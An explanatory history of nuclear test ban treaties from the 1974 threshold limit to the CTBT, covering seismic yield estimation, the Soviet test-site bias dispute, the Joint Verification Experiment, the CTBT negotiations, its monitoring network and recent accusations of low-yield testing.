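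The limit also mattered less as missiles became more accurate. Because the blast radius is proportional to the cube root of the yield, a warhead that lands half as far from its target needs only about an eighth of the yield. Designers also got better at predicting a weapon's full yield from a smaller test. Van der Vink and Paine counted about 220 American underground tests and about 278 Soviet ones between 1976 and 1990.

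Supporters of a complete ban thought the limit was so high that it was a distraction. Opponents feared it would lead to a complete ban, and some complained that it preserved the Soviet lead in large warheads. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Edward Ifft, the deputy head of the American delegation, defends the limit as a real constraint. He counts at least 24 Soviet tests and about a dozen American ones above 150 kilotons in the few years before it took effect. The treaty ended such tests, but only after both countries had almost two years to collect the data they wanted from them.

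### Nuclear explosions for civil engineering

The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to excavate, put out oil-well fires and explore the Earth's crust. It was considering using them to dig a canal that would divert northern water towards the Volga. By Ifft's account it eventually conducted 124 such explosions. The United States conducted 27, the last in 1973. Any of them could also have served as a weapon test, and India had just described its first nuclear explosion, in May 1974, as peaceful.

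With the summit days away, the negotiators could not work out how to cover both kinds of explosion in one treaty. Late one night, Ifft and an American colleague agreed with Timerbaev, without instructions, to recommend two treaties. The Americans went straight to their ambassador, who approved the idea.

President Ford and Brezhnev signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty on 28 May 1976. It counts any explosion at a declared weapons test site as a weapon test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful, so nobody has to judge an explosion's purpose. The limit for a single peaceful explosion is also 150 kilotons, but engineers could fire several charges together with a total yield of up to 1,500 kilotons. The Soviets accepted on-site inspections, which Khrushchev had refused in 1963, to check that no single charge in a group exceeded the limit. There was almost nothing to inspect, because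 both countries were losing interest in large civil explosions.

Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed to what officials called the "whoops" clause, under which one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations.

The Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990. President Carter set them aside to pursue a complete ban, partly because he feared senators would attach conditions that would block such a ban. President Reagan said that the United States could not verify compliance with them. The United States and the Soviet Union had announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit, but they did not exchange the data that the 1974 treaty required on ratification. Each was to give the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct part of its test sites. Without those figures, American analysts had to estimate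 the yields of Soviet tests with formulas based on other sites.

### From magnitude to kilotons

Seismologists estimate a test's yield in two steps. They first measure its magnitude, usually from the P-wave. At each station they divide the size of the ground movement by the time one wave takes to pass, take the logarithm and add a correction for distance. They then average the results from many stations. To turn the magnitude into a yield, they use a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

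magnitude = a + b log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Here a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the amount by which the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude causes a large error in the estimated yield. If b is 0.8, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimate by about a third.

American analysts had fitted their formula mainly to explosions in Nevada, where the Earth's interior is unusually hot. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, attributes the heat to the movement of the North American and Pacific plates. The rock deep beneath the Nevada test site, which may be partly molten, absorbs much of a P-wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, stable ground above cold, solid rock, which transmits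 the waves strongly. An explosion there therefore registers as larger on a distant seismometer than an equal explosion in Nevada.

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these formulas for explosions in hard rock below the water table, with Y for the yield in kilotons:

- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y
- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

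Suppose the Soviet Union tests at exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to that magnitude gets log₁₀ Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 2.67. The analyst would therefore estimate the yield of this legal test at about 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives slightly different constants, 4.45 and 0.77 for the Soviet site and 3.87 and 0.86 for Nevada. With these, a 150-kiloton test at the Soviet site has a magnitude of 6.13, which would correspond to about 420 kilotons in Nevada. The constants the American government used in the 1980s were secret, so these figures indicate the size of the problem but do not reproduce what officials calculated at the time.

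By Khalturin and colleagues' formulas, a seismic magnitude of 5.8 corresponds to about 210 kilotons in Nevada but only 63 at Semipalatinsk. This difference also casts doubt on the suggestion in the Pentagon's June 1974 paper to set the limit at magnitude 5.8, since the paper called for limits that applied equally to both countries.

To correct for the difference, analysts subtract a "bias" from the magnitude of a Soviet test before they use the Nevada formula. Seismologists could estimate this bias without visiting Kazakhstan by using surface waves, which travel through the crust and largely avoid the hot rock deep below Nevada. When they compared Soviet and Nevada tests that produced equally strong surface waves, they found that the P-wave magnitudes of the Soviet tests were 0.3 to 0.4 units higher. American officials already had evidence of the bias from an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in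 1965. The rock there resembles that of the Soviet sites, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### The charge of cheating

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet explosions well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction. But they recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to make sure they did not underestimate Soviet tests.

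By Khalturin and colleagues' formulas, 150-kiloton tests at the two sites differ by 0.4 magnitude units. If an analyst subtracts only half of that difference, 0.2 units, a Soviet test at the legal limit still looks like about 265 kilotons.

Critics of the treaty saw the correction as an excuse. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that Carter's officials had lowered their estimates to avoid confronting Moscow. It adds that within a year the Soviets again appeared to be testing at twice the limit. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan did grow markedly in about 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment lists other possible reasons, including a Soviet decision to move large tests there from Novaya Zemlya. Tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty.

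The Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress in the 1980s that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Scientists publicly disputed this, including Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed the charge on a failure to account properly for the geology. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. About as many American tests had estimates above the limit when analysts measured them the same way. Random error would produce this pattern if both countries tested up to the limit, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to exceed it.

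Lynn Sykes, a geophysicist who had been on the 1974 delegation, and his colleagues calculated the yields of the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Using a bias of 0.35, they got an average of 150 kilotons, and their highest estimate was 161.

The administration also based an argument on the uncertainty of seismic estimates. Officials described them as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a government planning to cheat has to consider the odds before the test. A 300-kiloton explosion has about one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being estimated at 600 or more. The chance that two such explosions would both appear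 legal is about one in 1,600.

This reasoning applies only to random error. A systematic error affects every test in the same way, and a country that knew about it could exploit it to cheat. In this case, the main systematic error made Soviet tests look too large, so it would have exposed cheating sooner.

Some of those who disputed the charge had a stake in the argument. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Sykes had advised on it, and Paine worked for a group that campaigned for a test ban. Livermore, a weapons laboratory, had no such reason to defend the Soviet record, but its statistical studies also found that Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

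Even the US government was divided over whether the Soviets had probably broken the treaty. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that a committee of six agencies split evenly on the question in 1987, when he was the State Department's technical lead on testing. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of Defense's office believed they had, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie in favour of accusing the Soviets of a probable violation. Hafemeister thinks politics influenced the process, because the accusation relieved the pressure to accept the complete ban that the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was proposing.

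In June 1988 the head of the arms control agency told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He said this "is why we say that it is likely" the Soviets were violating the treaty. The argument was poor, because being unable to verify compliance is not evidence of a violation. Ifft points out that nobody has established whether the Soviets or the Americans ever exceeded the limit by accident. The treaty made allowance for such accidents, and the seismic evidence gives little support to the more serious charge of repeated tests at twice the limit.

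### A private group sets up seismometers

The best way to determine the size of the bias was to put instruments near the Soviet test site. In 1979 American negotiators proposed a station inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviets accepted within months. The United States then withdrew the offer because it had restricted technology exports after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

An environmental organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), succeeded where the two governments had failed. Over lunch in late 1985, Thomas Cochran, Stan Norris and Bill Arkin of the NRDC wondered whether a private group could listen for secret American tests in Nevada. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, quotes Norris's account in *Joint Verification Experiments*, published on Arms Control Wonk. The three soon extended the idea to both countries' test sites. Governments usually left verification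 until the end of a negotiation, but Cochran wanted to have it ready beforehand.

Cochran found a partner in Yevgeny Velikhov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Their organisations signed an agreement in May 1986 and installed three temporary seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and did not resume it until February 1987, so at first the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record. Their recordings of other signals could still show how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

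In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three chemical explosions in the region. Khalturin and colleagues list two charges of 9 tons, with magnitudes of about 3.1, and one of 20 tons, with a magnitude of only 2.7. The larger charge blew out through the surface, so less of its energy went into the rock. Analysts face the same problem with nuclear tests, because an explosion's signal depends on how it is buried as well as on its yield.

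The project's main achievement was political, because it showed that the Soviet government would let Americans run seismometers close to its most secret test site. American universities then negotiated a larger network of about 20 planned stations. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations of its own. The White House rejected the proposal but also complained that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet tests.

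### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred to measure explosions with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave spreading through the rock crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable gets shorter, which shows the speed of the shock wave, and a larger explosion produces a faster shock wave.

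The Office of Technology Assessment gives a formula from Los Alamos for the first few thousandths of a second, when the type of rock makes relatively little difference:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

R is the distance in metres that the shock wave has travelled, W is the yield in kilotons and t is the time in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion has travelled about 15 metres and that from a 300-kiloton explosion about 17. Because doubling the yield adds only two metres, the surveyors must know exactly where both holes are. An error of one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

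Officials said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismometers could be as accurate once calibrated with a few explosions of known yield at the Soviet test site. CORRTEX could measure those yields, and would be unnecessary after that.

CORRTEX was also useless for policing a complete ban, because inspectors had to know the site of a test in advance to drill beside it. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that opponents of further limits saw this as an advantage. They thought that the more time negotiators spent on such methods, the easier it would be "to stave off demands" for a complete ban.

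In 1986 Reagan offered to negotiate further limits on testing, step by step, once the two countries had fixed the verification of the existing treaties, and Gorbachev accepted this sequence. Weapons scientists from both sides met in Geneva in 1987 and, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, decided to compare their methods on two real explosions. Krepon credits the NRDC with prompting the governments to act. The NRDC probably made refusal more awkward, but the administration itself wanted the experiment in order to win Soviet acceptance of CORRTEX.

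On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and on 14 September Americans measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. An American participant told the Los Angeles Times that the rock samples from Kazakhstan were the first Soviet geological data the team had seen (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*).

The Nevada test embarrassed the supporters of CORRTEX. According to press reports, the cables gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. The State Department said the explosion had complied with the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, had correctly measured 140 kilotons. The excess in the cable readings was within the method's stated margin of error, so they did not show a violation. But American officials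 had to make the same allowance for error in their own test that seismologists had been asking them to make for Soviet tests.

The Soviet test gave a clearer result. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves and formulas worked out before the experiment to estimate its yield at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. The Soviet Union also supplied the yields of five earlier tests, but the American government refused to publish them. A Soviet journal published the yields of many others. A Norwegian station had recorded waves traveling through the crust from four of these tests, and the yields estimated from those waves were all within 30 percent of the published figures.

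### Settlement and ratification

In early 1990 President Bush's report to Congress dropped the phrase "likely violation" and stated only that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Hafemeister believes that officials needed the CORRTEX measurements before they could change their position, although the seismologists had already estimated the bias correctly.

Shared measurement worked well here because most of the dispute was about one physical quantity. The rock under Semipalatinsk had not changed since 1976, so a better value for the bias also improved the estimates of every earlier test there. A joint experiment could not have settled an accusation about past behaviour so easily if the behaviour had left no permanent record, or if the two sides had disagreed about what the treaty meant. The Soviet offer to take part was also some evidence of innocence, though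 weak, because, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, a government that had been cheating would have had good reason to keep calibration equipment away from its test site.

The experiment did not resolve the political disagreement behind the charge. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the American wish to keep testing new designs, not verification, was always the obstacle to stricter limits. Bush's position in 1990 supports their argument. When he sent the two treaties to the Senate, he said that the country needed an unspecified period of experience with them before it could consider further limits.

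The new verification protocols, finished that June, let each country use CORRTEX at the other's tests above 50 kilotons and send inspectors to those above 35. Each could also record selected tests at three seismic stations on the other's territory. The Senate approved the treaties by 98 votes to none on 25 September, and they entered into force on 11 December. Soviet teams later measured two American tests under the new rules. The United States had demanded the rules but never used them to measure a Soviet test, because the Soviet Union had held its last one seven weeks before the treaties entered into force.

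## The 1996 treaty against all nuclear explosions

### How four governments stopped testing

The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990, partly because it was losing the use of its main test site. In February 1989 two underground tests near Semipalatinsk had leaked radioactive material. Olzhas Suleimenov, a popular Kazakh poet, used a television appearance to call for a protest, and tens of thousands of people came. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) reports that many people credit the movement he started with making Moscow cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. Gorbachev declared a moratorium in October 1991, and Boris Yeltsin kept to it as president of Russia after the Soviet Union broke up.

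Johnson, who coordinated Greenpeace's test ban campaign until 1992, gives protesters much of the credit for what followed. The French case supports her view. President Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992, weeks after the Greens, who wanted a test ban, won almost 15 percent of the vote in regional elections. He probably expected the other nuclear powers to go on testing, which would have given France an excuse to resume.

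Congress forced President Bush to halt American nuclear tests. Senator Mark Hatfield and his allies attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill that also contained money for Texas and other states Bush needed in the 1992 election. Bush could not veto the moratorium alone, so he signed the whole bill, days after the last American test on 23 September. The law still allowed up to 15 tests before October 1996, but the government could hold a safety or reliability test only if it planned to build the resulting improvements into its warheads, and doing so would have been very expensive.

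President Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, heard the weapons laboratories argue for more tests and concluded that the stockpile did not need them. Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993. Britain tested its bombs in Nevada, so it had to stop too, although it already had one ready to test in a shaft.

In 1993 China was the only declared nuclear power still testing. On 5 October VERTIC, a small London research group, used public satellite images and seismic data to identify a Chinese test within hours. The Chinese government first called it an earthquake, but admitted the test the next day and for the first time committed itself to a test ban treaty by 1996.

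### The bargain over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In January 1994, talks on a full ban opened at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that then had 38 member states. The Cold War was over, and the United States and Russia were no longer racing to field new warheads against each other. They also had a deadline, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995 and the nuclear powers wanted to make the treaty permanent. States that had renounced nuclear weapons had long been promised a test ban in return. A 1990 conference to review the treaty had broken down because the United States would not promise a test ban.

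In May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely. In the same package they promised to complete a test ban by 1996 and called on the nuclear powers to show "utmost restraint" until then. China tested a bomb four days later. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests. Iran's ambassador remarked that the wish to win the extension had restrained the nuclear powers better than their moratoria had.

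He had a point, since the other states had now given up their strongest leverage. Public anger partly replaced that leverage. People protested in the streets in Australia, Japan, Germany and elsewhere, and shoppers boycotted French wine. France stopped in January 1996, after six tests. China kept testing about twice a year until it signed the new treaty that September.

### Agreeing on zero

The nuclear powers all said they wanted a comprehensive ban, but most hoped to exempt some very small explosions. Johnson reports the limits they discussed among themselves in 1994.

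| State | Largest explosion it wanted to allow (TNT equivalent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms |
| United Kingdom | about 45 kilograms |
| Russia | 10 tons |
| France | 100 to 300 tons |
| China | perhaps 500 tons, though in public it opposed any release of nuclear energy |

The American figure came from a safety rule. Designers consider a warhead safe if a sharp blow, such as a bullet strike, has less than one chance in a million of causing a nuclear yield above the equivalent of 1.8 kilograms of TNT. They had checked this with "hydronuclear" experiments, in which a chain reaction starts but releases very little energy.

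By June 1995 the Pentagon was pressing for a 500-ton limit. Thomas Cochran, who had organised the private seismic stations in Kazakhstan, and his colleague Christopher Paine argued that designers could study fusion in a boosted weapon at yields of only 100 to 200 tons. The Pentagon's limit would therefore have let experienced states develop new primaries. In August JASON, a group of scientists whom O'Leary had asked for advice, concluded that explosions below a kiloton would do little to keep the stockpile safe.

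France moved first, accepting on 10 August a wording proposed by Australia that bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". A French spokesman confirmed that this meant zero yield. Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban" the next day. Britain followed in September, and China and Russia in the spring of 1996. The hated French tests may have made agreement easier, because France expected them to supply the data it would need to accept a ban without exceptions.

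The treaty never defines a nuclear explosion. India proposed banning any release of nuclear energy from material compressed by chemical explosives, but Western diplomats dismissed the idea. The zero-yield standard therefore depends on how the negotiators said they understood the Australian wording. Kimball writes that all the major negotiating parties read it as banning any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, while allowing subcritical experiments.

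Proposals for a broader ban failed. Indonesia wanted to forbid computer simulations of tests. Iran wanted governments to close their test sites, but the United States replied that the sites were also research laboratories. Germany and Sweden proposed a ban on preparing to test, which would have addressed the weakness that the Soviet Union exploited in 1961. France, Russia, Britain, the United States and Australia opposed it, arguing that preparations were hard to define and would be expensive to monitor.

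### Peaceful explosions and inspections

China insisted on the right to use nuclear explosions in civil engineering. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not give up a promising technology forever. Most other delegations saw this as a loophole, because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. India made China's position more awkward by proposing to extend the right to any state that had already carried out a peaceful explosion, as India claimed to have done in 1974.

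Canada and China worked out a compromise on peaceful nuclear explosions in June 1996. The treaty bans them, but any party can ask a review conference to consider allowing them. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and a second conference would then have to amend the treaty, also by consensus. Any party could stop the process at either stage, so China kept little more than the principle that such explosions might one day be allowed.

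The negotiators disagreed about what evidence could justify an inspection, whereas the dispute in 1963 had been over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted to use its own intelligence, while China wanted requests to rest on the treaty's shared monitoring network. Both governments treated this as an issue that could lead them to reject the treaty. The final text allows a state to cite either kind of evidence. Any party can request an inspection, which needs the approval of at least 30 of the 51 states on the Executive Council. No state has a veto, although the Soviet Union had demanded one in 1958.

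### The rule of 44 states

The negotiators left the conditions for entry into force until late because this part had been easy in other treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by only three named states and any 40 others. It took effect in 1970, 22 years before China and France joined. Many delegations wanted a similarly flexible rule for the test ban. The United States suggested that if the treaty was not in force after two years, a conference could waive the missing ratifications, provided all five recognised nuclear powers had ratified.

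Britain, Russia and China refused because they did not want the treaty to bind anyone until it also bound India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The British ambassador thought that a strict rule would reassure Pakistan enough to sign, and that India would not want to be left out alone.

Naming the three states would have offended many governments, so the negotiators looked for a longer list that included them. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman, first tried a list of the 37 states that were due to host certain monitoring stations. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the network. The final list names 44 states, all of which must ratify the treaty. These states took part in the talks as members of the recently enlarged conference and had nuclear power or research reactors.

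India had called for an end to testing as early as 1954, but its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, objected that the 1996 treaty would preserve an inequality, since five states would keep well-tested arsenals and could improve them without further tests. India said it would accept the treaty only if all parties committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years, a condition the nuclear powers would not accept.

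India's complaint about inequality was fair. In November 1995 the US Energy Department had announced a series of subcritical experiments with plutonium, which alarmed several delegations. But India also wanted to keep its own option to test. American newspapers reported in late 1995 that it was preparing a nuclear test, which Prime Minister Rao seems to have called off. India showed little interest when other non-aligned states tried to strengthen the treaty's language on disarmament, which suggests that it was looking for a reason to stay out.

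George Perkovich, an American expert on South Asia, warned in June 1996 that a rule requiring India to ratify would inflame Indian politics and defeat its own purpose. Ghose gave a similar warning in July, saying that any countries that insisted on including India "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, and in August India blocked the treaty text. Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. Pakistan voted in favour but did not sign, contrary to the British theory. The United States and 70 other countries signed on 24 September, the first day they could.

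A looser rule might have been possible. Johnson interviewed a former State Department official who remembered a Russian memo from that summer. In it, Russia suggested that the five nuclear powers could sign the treaty among themselves and then open it to others, as in 1963. If the official remembered correctly, Russia could have accepted a treaty that did not depend on India. Few diplomats in Geneva knew of the memo.

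### What replaced the tests

When O'Leary consulted the American weapons laboratories in 1993, most of their officials wanted more tests. As a substitute, the government set up a programme called stockpile stewardship in 1994, which pays the laboratories to find out by other means whether ageing warheads still work.

Much of this work takes place on computers. Scientists build a model of an exploding warhead, check it against measurements from the thousand or so past American tests, and use it to predict the effect of a crack, a corroded part or a replacement made by a new process. Subcritical experiments in Nevada help supply the data these models need on how plutonium behaves under extreme pressure.

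Scientists at the National Ignition Facility at Livermore study fusion on a tiny scale by using 192 laser beams to crush a capsule of fusion fuel a few millimetres wide. This briefly creates conditions otherwise found in stars and hydrogen bombs. In December 2022 a capsule released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Scientists can use such experiments to check whether their models get the physics right, though not to prove that a whole warhead will explode.

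Congress also requires the laboratory directors to certify annually that the programme is meeting its objectives. They have done so every year since 1996, most recently in September 2025, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

Stewardship divided the opposition inside the laboratories. By 1995, in Johnson's account, some laboratory scientists still wanted to test, but others had a stake in the well-funded new projects. On the day he accepted zero yield, Clinton strengthened the offer with six conditions modelled partly on those of 1963. He promised money for stewardship, modern laboratories, the ability to resume testing, and better monitoring and intelligence. He also said he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if his advisers, including the laboratory directors, could no longer vouch for a critical type of warhead. The people with the most to lose from a ban thus got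 large budgets and a yearly say in whether the country could continue without testing.

Stewardship has replaced testing well enough that the case for testing old designs is now weak. Kimball, who campaigns for the treaty, says that stewardship has proved more effective than its planners expected. Less predictably, Brandon Williams, whom President Trump chose to run the agency in charge of the warheads, told senators at his 2025 confirmation hearing that he would not advise testing.

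### The monitoring network

The treaty set up an organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, to check compliance. The CTBTO is officially still preparing for the treaty to enter into force, but it already runs most of the International Monitoring System. When complete, the system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. A conference abstract, *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, gives the planned number of each type of facility.

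| Technology | Stations | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary | Waves through the ground, mainly from underground tests |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 also detect noble gases | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |

A few hydroacoustic stations can cover the oceans because sound travels very far in water. The noble gas detectors mainly measure radioactive xenon. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep out through rock that traps the other debris of an underground explosion. Seismometers can detect an explosion, but xenon is often the only proof that it was nuclear.

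The CTBTO (2025) reported that technicians had installed 301 of the monitoring network's 321 stations by June 2025. The organization as a whole costs its member states about $140 million a year. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world. In 2012, the National Research Council found that the seismic stations could detect tests well below a kiloton in most of the places where a test is likely, unless the tester muffled the explosion. In 1959, American delegates had thought that a network of about 170 posts could reliably identify tests only down to about 20 kilotons.

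North Korea's nuclear tests gave the treaty's monitoring network a real trial. The first test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton by most estimates, but about 20 stations detected it even though the network was only about 60 percent complete. The network also detected all five later tests, the last in September 2017.

The treaty nevertheless bans many explosions that the monitoring network cannot detect. According to a National Academy of Sciences table that Kimball reprints, tests with yields below 10 tons are likely to escape detection. In some circumstances a state could hide a test of up to a kiloton or two, for example by decoupling, but it probably could not hide a larger one. Tests small enough to hide are too small for developing a modern thermonuclear weapon, though experienced states might learn something about primaries from them.

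### The Senate vote of 1999

In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Clinton needed 67 in favour. Republican opponents argued that the treaty would make modernising American weapons harder and that other countries would cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They also doubted that stewardship could keep the warheads reliable, and pointed out that the monitoring network was unfinished.

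Supporters answered that the United States had tested more than anyone else and would gain the least from another round of testing, so a ban would do more to hold back countries such as China, which had tested far less. This argument resembles McNamara's defence of the 1963 treaty, and it was sound. The opponents' doubts about stewardship and monitoring were also reasonable in 1999, when neither had much of a record. Both have since performed better than the sceptics feared. The objection that has held up best is that countries could cheat with very small explosions.

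Kimball calls the debate brief and highly partisan, and party politics certainly played a part. Clinton's task was also harder than Kennedy's. The Joint Chiefs could accept the 1963 treaty because it let them go on testing underground, whereas senators in 1999 had to rely on a substitute for testing that was only five years old. No president has put the treaty to a vote since. In 2009 Obama promised to pursue ratification, but he never had the votes, and the first Trump administration announced in 2018 that it would not seek ratification.

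### New tests and a withdrawn ratification

India tested in May 1998. Atal Bihari Vajpayee had authorised tests two years earlier, during a government that lasted 12 days, and he carried them out soon after returning to power. Pakistan tested within weeks. Both countries then declared moratoria on testing, which they have kept. Vajpayee told the United Nations that September that India had "already accepted the basic obligation" of the treaty and would not block its entry into force. Neither country has signed the treaty, nor has North Korea, the only state to have held a publicly confirmed test this century.

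Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, but Vladimir Putin revoked the ratification on 2 November 2023. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), his reason was the imbalance with the United States, which had never ratified the treaty. Putin said that Russia would not test unless the United States did so first, and Russia remains a signatory.

As of late 2026, the treaty has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, the latest by Tonga in July. It still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force. According to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

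Some of these governments are waiting for each other. At a conference in September 2025, Israel said its decision would depend on the situation in the region and complained of gaps in the monitoring stations there. Egypt said nobody could press for the test ban without also getting every state into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel has never joined. *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) also quotes El Salvador's delegate asking what message governments were sending by speaking to a nearly empty room.

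### Does the treaty work without being in force?

Supporters of the treaty point out that only countries that never signed it have tested since 1996, ten times in all. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said in EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* that his staff ran the network "as if we were into force". In January 2026 the CTBTO announced the longest period without a nuclear test since 1945.

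The treaty explains at most part of the fall in testing. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had all stopped by the end of 1992, before negotiations began, and France had announced that its 1996 test would be its last. India and Pakistan stopped in 1998 without signing the treaty. These governments' reasons for stopping included protest at home, the end of the Cold War and, for the United States and France, enough data to rely on simulation.

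The treaty probably did more to keep countries from resuming nuclear tests than to make them stop. The moratorium of 1958 lasted less than three years, while the current American one has lasted 34, even though Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing. A government that wants to test has to explain itself to 187 other signatories, and it cannot expect to keep a test of any military importance secret.

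Signing also creates a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and in 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly stated that a test would defeat it. But under the general law of treaties, this duty ends once a signatory makes clear it does not intend to join. The American announcement of 2018 came close to making this clear, without formally withdrawing the signature. If the treaty were in force, a party wanting to leave would have to give six months' notice and explain which events had put its supreme interests at risk. These requirements would be a modest obstacle, but the notice would give other governments time to react.

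The lack of inspections is a bigger loss. Inspections hardly matter for large explosions, because the network would detect and locate them. For an explosion of a few tons or less, investigators may need instruments at the site to tell a banned test from a legal subcritical experiment. Until the treaty enters into force, they can go there only if the suspected government invites them.

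## The dispute over very small tests since 2019

### From suspicion to "an equal basis"

The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, but its monitoring network can reliably identify only those above about 500 tons. Since 2019 the American government has accused Russia and China of testing below that level. It has not publicly proved the accusation, and Russia and China could hardly disprove it without letting foreigners into their test sites. President Trump has since cited the alleged tests as a reason for the United States to test again.

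In 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests, according to Rodgers and Bermudez in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Washington research institute CSIS. That August the State Department raised "concerns" about China in a report on arms control compliance, writing that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". As Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the department did not allege a violation. The phrase "tests or experiments" could also cover subcritical experiments, which are legal.

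The department was firmer about Russia, accusing it of supercritical experiments, in which a chain reaction briefly sustains itself. Such an experiment can release so little energy that no one could distinguish it from ordinary explosives using seismometers abroad. Russia denies the accusation.

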